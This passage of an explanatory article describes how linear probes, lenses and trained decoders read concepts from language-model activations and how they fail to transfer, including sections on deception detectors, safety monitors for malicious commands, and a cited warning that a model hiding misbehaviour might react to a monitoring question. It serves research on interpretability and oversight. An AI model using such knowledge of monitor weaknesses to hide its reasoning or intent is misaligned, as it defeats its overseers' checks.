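# Reading concepts from a neural network's activations, and testing whether a probe works in a new context

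## What a probe reads and what it means for one to work

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen concept from the internal state of a neural network. The concept may be grammatical (this word is a noun), factual (this statement is true) or about behaviour (the next line will end in "rabbit"). Researchers fit the probe on labelled examples and leave the network unchanged. They use probes to study how networks arrive at their outputs and to monitor language models for signs of deception or misuse.

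### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and produces new text one token at a time. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

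Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in essence as:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ. It equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers up to ℓ have added. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position, and researchers usually take it from the residual stream.

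Even small models produce many activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A 20-token sentence therefore yields 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers. Whoever builds a probe has to choose which activations to use. Many researchers use those at the last token of a statement, because attention can carry information there from the whole sentence.

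### Why a concept may lie along a direction

A concept can correspond to a *direction* in the activation, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across many coordinates at once. Looking for a single coordinate that goes up whenever the text is about, say, France seldom works. Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, and nothing in the architecture of the residual stream gives its individual coordinates a special status.

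The additive design makes this plausible. Suppose an early layer adds roughly the same vector to the stream whenever the text mentions France. A later layer starts by taking weighted sums of the stream's coordinates, and one suitable weighted sum is enough to detect that vector. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum from outside the network, using one weight per coordinate. For example, if the activation is (2, 1, −1) and the weights are (0.5, 0, −1), the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A logistic probe then converts the sum x to a score between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives 0.88 here.

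The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Two findings support it. Linear probes succeed on many concepts and models, and adding a direction to a model's activations (*steering*) often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. However, no single direction captures some representations, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. There may also be more concepts than coordinates, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular and a probe for one concept will pick up a little of others.

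### Origin of the method

The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a linear classifier at every layer of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block of layers. Others had already trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015 to predict grammatical properties, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021).

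Alain and Bengio also explained that the falling error is odd because a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself. The form of the information improves with depth. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone recognize the lion in time to react. A linear probe measures whether a concept is available in a convenient form, so a low score does not show that the information is absent.

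### Three claims behind one good score

Suppose that a probe for truth separates true from false statements almost perfectly on examples held back from training. Readers of such a result often draw three conclusions from it:

- Readability: the information can be read from the activation.
- Use: the model's own later computation depends on that information.
- Transfer: the probe tracks the same concept in a new context, meaning a different topic, format, language, instruction or task.

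A probe's score is direct evidence only about whether a concept can be read from the network's activations. Even then, the builder must first rule out simpler explanations for the score, such as the probe having memorised its examples.

Success at reading a concept from a model's activations does not show that the model uses the concept, because the probe and the model are trained separately. As Belinkov points out, the probing score doesn't measure how the model produces its output. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

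Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use rhyming couplets to show the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. They gave models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) the first line of a couplet and trained probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from the activation at the line break, before the model wrote that line. In the largest model of each family, the probes could clearly read the coming rhyme. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than word frequencies, so the signal is specific to the rhyming task.

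They then tested whether the models use this information by *activation patching*: they replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme and let the model continue. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the continuations switched to the other couplet's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although patching the last word of the first line worked well in both. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% is uncertain (48% to 78%), but the difference between the models is too large for that to matter. In two of the three models, the rhyme can be read from the activation at the line break, but that information has almost no effect on what the model writes.

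Probes can also fail to transfer in more ordinary cases. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect. The team then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked these almost exactly backwards, scoring true statements as false and false ones as true.

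The reversal could happen because the probe tracks whether the city and country belong together, rather than whether the statement is true. They belong together in true "X is in Y" sentences but in false "X is not in Y" sentences, so such a probe would get everything right in the original context and everything wrong in the new one. The analysis by Poulis and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. In the early layers, the direction that flips under negation accounts for far more of the difference between true and false statements than the direction that does not flip. By the middle layers, the direction that does not flip accounts for more, and a probe fitted there on the plain statements handles the negated ones well.

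Activations can still contain the relevant information when a probe transfers poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that truth probes scored close to chance when a chat model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the study's kinds of truth and lying together did well on each, so the activations still contained the distinction between them. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes the same pattern for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Old probes lose accuracy in a new context because the relation between activations and correctness has changed, but new probes trained in that context work.

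Transfer sometimes succeeds. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines truth probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. The probes were right 97% of the time. A classifier that saw only the wording, trained and tested on the same data, was right 49% of the time, about chance.

Whether a probe works in a new context depends on both the original context and the new one, and testing it only in the original gives little warning of failure in the new one. *Latent Undertow* (2026) pools 29 datasets. The standard deviation of probe accuracy was about 0.01 across random splits of the pooled data, but between 0.25 and 0.30 when each test set was a whole dataset held out from training.

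### Accuracy, error rates and AUROC

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a detection. Suppose a probe for sarcasm gives three sarcastic messages (the positives) scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sincere ones (the negatives) scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The *true positive rate* is the share of positives that score above the threshold. The *false positive rate*, or false alarm rate, is the share of negatives that score above it. *Accuracy* is the share of all messages that fall on the correct side of the threshold.

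| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 0.50 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| 0.35 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

Accuracy depends on both the threshold and the mix of examples. If only one message in a hundred is sarcastic, a probe that labels every message "sincere" is 99% accurate but detects no sarcasm.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses as its definition. Computing it by hand means comparing every positive with every negative. The positive messages with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three negatives. The one with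 0.4 scores higher than the negatives at 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.6. The positive therefore scores higher in 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of 9 comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, as with the negated statements about cities, where the AUROC was about 0.

A probe can fail in a new context without any change in its AUROC. If the new context added 0.4 to all six scores, the AUROC would stay at 0.89 because the order would not change, but with the threshold still at 0.50, the probe would flag every message, sincere or not. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A monitor that checks mostly harmless conversations must raise very few false alarms, so *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026)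 reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% beside each AUROC, except for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives. With 50 negatives, a single false alarm already makes the false positive rate 2%.

### Concepts with and without an answer key

All of these numbers compare the probe with labels, so they are only as reliable as the labels. For some concepts, the labels are beyond dispute. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". A probe that predicts the rhyming word can be checked against the model's own output a few tokens later, and a prediction of "green" would be wrong.

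The output shows which word the model wrote, but not whether the model was preparing that word at the point where the probe reads. To test this, the team suppressed the components of the activation at the line break that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green", which changed the probabilities of the final word. The same change at other tokens had no effect. A *known-answer case* is a test input like this one, where something other than the probe establishes what the model represents.

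Such a case has been shown only for the model and position where someone checked it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. However, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that even large models seldom plan far ahead, though they often identify a rhyme early.

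Deceptive intent is a *concept without an answer key*, meaning that no independent method can label it with certainty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. The model's later output can't settle whether it made such an attempt, because a false sentence may also come from a mistake or a role the user asked for. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on a deception dataset agrees closely with the dataset's labels, but those labels may be wrong about intent.

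### The order of work

These distinctions suggest an order of work, both for building a probe and for judging someone else's:

1. Fit the probe on labelled or unlabelled examples from one context.
2. Run controls, to find out whether the score comes from the activations or from something simpler, such as the wording of the examples.
3. Test on known-answer cases, where the probe can be shown wrong. For a concept without an answer key, the nearest available cases are related concepts that do have one.
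4. Test in new contexts, with the probe left exactly as it was.
5. Set a threshold for the false alarms that the intended use can bear, and keep checking it once the probe is in service.

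## How to fit a probe to labelled or unlabelled examples

To fit a probe, a builder writes examples that differ in the concept, runs them through the model, saves the activations at a chosen layer and token, and computes one weight per coordinate. The builder then compares versions of the probe on held-out examples. With labels, computing the weights can be as simple as a subtraction. Some methods need no labels, but they often find a different concept from the one the builder wanted.

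### Writing the examples

Positive and negative examples should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made true and false statements by filling templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with matching and mismatched names. They used only facts that their Llama-2 models were very likely to have learned. If a model hasn't learned a fact, the label "true" is still correct but may not correspond to anything in the activation.

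Even in such tidy data, a probe might pick up how probable the text is instead of whether it is true. For the city statements, truth correlates strongly (r = 0.85) with the probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the text. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Training on both kinds of statement weakens the correlation. The resulting probes transferred better to other datasets, mostly because they did better on other negated statements. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to training data of the form "x is larger than y" also helped, although most of the test statements resembled neither.

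Adding opposite statements to the training data does not always fix a probe. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used small neural networks as probes on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on affirmative statements about six topics were right on only 37% to 41% of negated science facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose to between 53% and 60%, still poor for a yes-or-no task. Marks and Tegmark used different models, probes and statements, so comparing the two results does not show which difference mattered.

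### Choosing the layer and the token

Researchers usually fit a probe to the activation at the last token of a statement or at the full stop after it, because in models that write text from left to right, no earlier token's activation contains information from the whole statement.

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose where to place their probes. They gave Llama-2-13B a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabelled "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied activations from that run into the original one at a time, and measured how far each moved the model's answer towards TRUE. Three groups of activations had a large effect. The first was at the city's name and probably encodes which city it is. The second was at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The third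 was at the end of the statement and its full stop, and they placed their probes there, at layer 15. They preferred the full stop to the last word because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China", for instance, were grouped together.

Patching is practical only when the model gives an answer that the patch can change. Otherwise, the builder fits a probe at each of several layers and compares the probes. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) did this on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the best results about three quarters of the way through the network. That is a reasonable place to start, but the best layer varies with the model and the concept.

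If a builder tries 30 layers and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. Builders usually avoid this by dividing the examples into three sets: one to fit the weights, one to choose the layer and other settings, and one to test the final probe once. Related examples must stay in the same set. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each trivia question and put all the answers to a question in the same set, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognising the question.

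### Difference in means

Once the activations are saved, the simplest probe takes the average activation of the positive examples, μ⁺, and subtracts the average of the negative ones, μ⁻:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation x is the weighted sum w·x. The natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates. Four true statements give (3, 2), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 1), and four false ones give the same numbers with minus signs. The true statements average (2, 2) and the false ones (−2, −2), so the difference is w = (4, 4) and the threshold is 0. The true statements score 20, 12, 20 and 12, and the false ones score −20, −12, −20 and −12, so the probe classifies all eight training examples correctly.

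But weights of (4, 0) or (0, 4) would also classify all eight statements correctly. The first coordinate might represent truth and the second how familiar the sentence sounds, or the other way round. We can't tell which from these data, and more examples of the same kind would not help. The difference in means gives both coordinates equal weight, which works while they vary together but can cause errors in a new context where they don't.

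### Correcting for other variation

The difference in means ignores how the activations scatter around their averages. The corrected version divides out that scatter:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's class average. It describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis. In the toy data, both coordinates have a variance of 0.5 and do not vary together, so the correction gives (8, 8), which leaves the direction unchanged. If the first coordinate had a variance of 2 instead, the corrected weights would be (2, 8). The probe would then rely mainly on the second coordinate because it is less noisy, whether or not that coordinate represents truth.

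The correction matters most when another feature overlaps with the concept. Suppose that truth adds (2, 0) to the activation, falsehood adds (−2, 0), and the topic adds a multiple of (1, 1) between −3 and 3. If topics are equally spread over true and false statements, the difference in means is (4, 0), which is the same direction as truth. But a probe that uses this direction still misclassifies some statements. For example, a true statement with a topic value of −3 has the activation (−1, −3) and scores −4, so the probe classifies it as false.

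The weights (1, −1) make no mistakes, because the topic's contribution cancels and every true statement scores 2. The corrected method chooses a direction close to this one. But the model does not represent truth along (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to an activation is the same as adding (2, 0) and subtracting (1, 1), and subtracting (1, 1) changes the topic. The best direction for classifying examples can therefore differ from the direction along which the model represents the concept.

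### Logistic regression

Logistic regression searches for the weights w and offset b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The first term is large when examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary or barely on the right side. The second is a penalty on large weights (*regularisation*), and λ sets its strength. A probe on 4,096 coordinates with a few hundred examples needs it, because some set of weights will almost always separate so few points perfectly, even with random labels. Tillman and Mossing got their best results on raw activations with the equivalent of λ = 1,000.

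Logistic regression with little or no penalty also moves towards (1, −1) in the example with topics. Marks and Tegmark proved that it finds the same direction as the corrected difference in means when there is unlimited data and both classes have the same scatter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also uses linear support vector machines, which directly find the boundary with the widest gap on both sides, and small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries.

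To see which directions the model uses, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the city statements, then added or subtracted each probe's direction while the model classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false. A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. In Llama-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for the reverse. The difference in means scored 0.77 and 0.90, although both probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In Llama-2-70B the two directions scored similarly, with 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference in means.

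A large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. The pair also computed a difference in means between probable and improbable continuations of non-factual text. That direction was a poor truth probe overall, yet it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. This may be because true statements about vocabulary also tend to be probable.

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
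| Difference in means | Steering, tests on other kinds of data, few examples | Other features that overlap with the concept cause errors |
| Corrected difference in means | New examples of the same kind as the training data | Σ is hard to estimate with fewer examples than coordinates |
| Regularised logistic regression | Accuracy on familiar data with many labels | Its direction may not be the one that the model uses |

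Probe-fitting methods often differ little in accuracy. On datasets other than the training set, the plain difference in means did about as well as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B models, but worse in the 7B model. The difference in means takes one line of code and has nothing to tune, so it is worth computing even when the final probe will use another method.

### Pooling over tokens

For a passage of several hundred tokens, the builder must either use the activation from one token or combine the activations from many tokens into one. *Mean pooling* averages the activations over all tokens. *Max pooling* takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens, so the result may combine coordinate 1 from the third token with coordinate 2 from the ninetieth.

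In Tillman and Mossing's tests on raw activations, reading only the last token beat both mean and max pooling. Averaging dilutes a signal that appears at only a few tokens. Max pooling makes sense only if a high value on a single coordinate is meaningful, which is rarely true in the residual stream. The best choice also depends on where the model gathers the information. Long conversations, in which a harmful request may appear anywhere, need other designs.

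### Prompted probing

Another method, *prompted probing*, adds a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", so that the model gathers the relevant information at a known place, the point where it is about to answer. A linear probe reads the activation there, and its output replaces the model's own yes or no.

Tillman and Mossing compared this with ordinary probes on four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to trivia questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes generally did best when there were few labelled examples. They also transferred comparatively well, and probes trained on English passages did better on other languages with the question than without it.

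An alternative to fitting a probe is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No". This baseline needs no training data and performed well, but all the main kinds of probe beat it when given enough labels. Their advantage was largest for wrong trivia answers. Adding the model's own answer to the probe's inputs improved the results by almost nothing. The experiment did not use carefully written prompts or give the model time to reason before answering, either of which might have improved the baseline.

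Prompted probing has two drawbacks. First, the model has to process the passage again with the question attached, whereas an ordinary probe reuses activations that the model computed anyway. Putting the question only at the end reduces the extra computation, because several questions can then share the processing of the passage. Second, activations taken after the question reflect the model's response to it, which may differ from anything the model represented while it wrote the text. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model inclined to hide its misbehaviour might react to the question itself. An ordinary probe avoids this risk because it adds no text.

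### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from unlabelled activations. Researchers call the directions *features* and hope each one corresponds to a single recognisable concept. If so, a probe that uses features as inputs should need fewer examples and be easier to understand.

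Tillman and Mossing trained an SAE with about half a million features, of which 64 are active at each token. They took each feature's highest value over the passage (max pooling), kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. Max pooling was crucial, although it had hurt probes on raw activations. These probes beat ordinary last-token probes on most tasks. Sentiment was the exception, probably because the last token already contains most of the signal and the other tokens add noise. Combining SAE features with prompting did not substantially improve the results further.

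*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for SAE probes. It tested them in four situations where clean features ought to help: little data, unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve on that set alone.

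SAE probes are particularly weak at transfer. In two of Tillman and Mossing's four comparisons between kinds of text, they transferred worse than ordinary probes with the same accuracy on familiar text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered from the given passage. On the training dataset, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and ordinary probes about 90%. On other datasets, the accuracy of both was erratic. The SAE contained good features for some of those datasets, but the search on the training data had not found them. Using more features at once raised accuracy on the training dataset but did not improve on the best single feature elsewhere.

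If someone has already trained an SAE for the model, it is therefore worth trying alongside an ordinary probe for comparison. Training an SAE solely to improve a probe is hard to justify on this evidence.

### Fitting without labels

Sometimes nobody can supply the labels, for example when the questions are too hard for people to answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true instead of labels. The method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has four steps.

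1. Turn each question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and collect the activation at the last token of each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and the average "No" activation from all the "No" ones. Without this step, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the final word.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average over all pairs of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
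4. Answer a question with the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this part 0. The second part penalizes such a probe because it is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. A pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

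Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can divide the answers into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This choice uses a small amount of information from the labels, though they also describe a way to avoid that in principle.

Over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Prompting the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed at about 83%. This suggested that CCS could find the correct answer in a model's activations even when the model's output is wrong.

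### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with more than ten words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe only detects whether a question has more than ten words. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent such a solution or that training will find it.

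To address that gap, they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt asking whether a film review was positive or negative. On the language model Chinchilla-70B, CCS's accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Many of its runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, each prompt mentioned whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The team notes that the probes may instead have only detected whether two words in the prompt matched. Either way, the probes had not found the sentiment. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained it.

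The same failures affected *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations differ most and uses no logical condition. CCS and PCA also agreed on individual answers more often than their accuracies would predict. The logical condition seems to contribute little, and both methods pick up whichever difference is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction in step 2, which removes the most prominent difference, the one between "Yes" and "No". CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

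Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency alone can never guarantee that a probe has found truth, however many logical conditions are added, because other properties can be just as consistent. "Most people believe this", for example, behaves much like truth under negation, and Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". Farquhar and colleagues add that there is good reason to expect a language model to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps it predict what they will write. A probe that tracked a coherent character's beliefs instead of the truth would pass any test of coherence.

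### Harder tests of label-free methods

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to train the probe on labels from a task that people can judge and hope that it also works on one they can't. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with CCS, PCA and methods that prompt the model directly, using Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The easy-to-hard probe learned only from number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

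The study first added prominent distractions to school mathematics problems, where the task was to recognise correct solutions. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. For a set of politicians' claims and similar statements, the prompt asked whether each one was factually correct. Nearly every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its factual correctness. The only exceptions were probes that combined many PCA directions.

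Canavan and colleagues then made the training examples unbalanced, as they would be for a monitor that looks for rare misbehaviour. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never uses those sequences, reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Imbalance had mixed effects on the mathematics problems, where CCS and PCA did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which the team had not expected, but clearly worse when every solution was right.

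The last test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about as confident about politics as about mathematics. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one prompting method classified all the liberal answers as correct.

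Combining many probes, or training one probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, helped in some tests but not reliably. Some of the datasets were artificial, and the study left out methods that retrain the model. However, the team used labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true". Someone with no labels could do neither, and could not tell if the probe had found political leaning instead of truth. Even a small labelled set in which truth and the likely distractions differ would expose that mistake.

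## Decoders that answer in words, and how to check what they say

A probe tests for one thing, which its builder chose in advance. A *verbal decoder* is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it, or answers questions about it, in words. It can reveal something that the user did not think to look for. But it can also write a fluent, detailed and false description, whereas a probe's only possible error is a wrong score. Simpler methods called lenses reduce this risk by listing only words that the activation makes the model being studied likely to produce.

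### The logit lens

A transformer chooses its next token by multiplying the last layer's activation by a fixed matrix, W_U, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Each row produces a weighted sum, as a linear probe does. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The *logit lens* applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

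logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its last step.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "rabbit" with weights (1, 0) and "green" with weights (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). If we leave out the rescaling, the scores are 3 and 1, so "rabbit" gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88.

The logit lens needs no training and works reasonably well in late layers, where the remaining layers add little to the residual stream. In earlier layers its output is often unreadable, because the model may represent the same information along different directions there. If an early layer represented "rabbit" along the second coordinate and later layers moved it to the first, the lens would decode the early activation (1, 3) as "green".

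### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how changes at an early layer affect the last one. The method has three steps:

1. For a given prompt, calculate how much each coordinate of the last layer's activation would change if each coordinate of the activation at layer ℓ changed very slightly. Include the effects on later tokens. These ratios form a matrix called the Jacobian.
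2. Average the matrix over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get J(ℓ).
3. Multiply the activation by J(ℓ) before applying the model's last step: softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ)h)).

In the example with two words, J(ℓ) would swap the coordinates, turning (1, 3) into (3, 1), which the lens correctly reads as "rabbit". The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves every activation unchanged. J(ℓ) is averaged over prompts because a matrix from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the way that prompt uses the concept.

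An older alternative, the *tuned lens*, fits a matrix for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final output rather than the intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens can show such steps. In one test, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" in early layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still, none of which the model wrote.

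Another test checked whether the model uses what the lens reads. The team asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the soccer direction in the activations with the rugby direction, the model named rugby instead. Across 14 categories, these swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time.

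In its basic form, the lens can only list single tokens, so it misses concepts that take several tokens to write. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The few directions it finds active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

A concept can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage set in the past, its next word fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. So a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model is not using the concept.

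### Inserting an activation into another prompt

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, produce free text instead of a list of tokens. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, describe the procedure they share:

1. Run the target model (the model under study) on a text and save the activation at one token.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder token and a question, such as "What is the name of the city?"
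3. Run the decoder on the second prompt, but replace its activation at the placeholder with the saved one.
4. Let the decoder continue writing.

The decoder is usually another copy of the target model and needs no training. If it is a different model, the user first has to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. Li and colleagues tried this with Llama and Ministral models, and accuracy was mostly poor.

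The usual way of scoring Patchscopes makes it look better than it is. The tester inserts the activation at each layer of the decoder in turn, which gives 32 answers for Llama-3.1-8B, and counts the result as correct if any answer contains the right word. For a question with few plausible answers, such as what someone's favourite sport is, a decoder can succeed by guessing.

### Training a decoder on questions

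*LatentQA*, also from 2024, trains the decoder to read activations. Before each training conversation comes a system prompt, an instruction for how the assistant should behave, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the correct answer is known from the system prompt.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to more kinds of question. An *Activation Oracle* is a copy of the target model that has learned to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

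h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars mean a vector's length, so the formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h. For example, if v is (3, 4), with length 5, and h is (0, 10), with length 10, the formula adds (6, 8) to h to get (6, 18). This puts activations of different sizes, such as those from different layers, on the same scale.

Activation Oracles learn from about a million examples of three kinds:

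- System-prompt questions, taken from LatentQA.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this statement true?", made from seven existing classification datasets.
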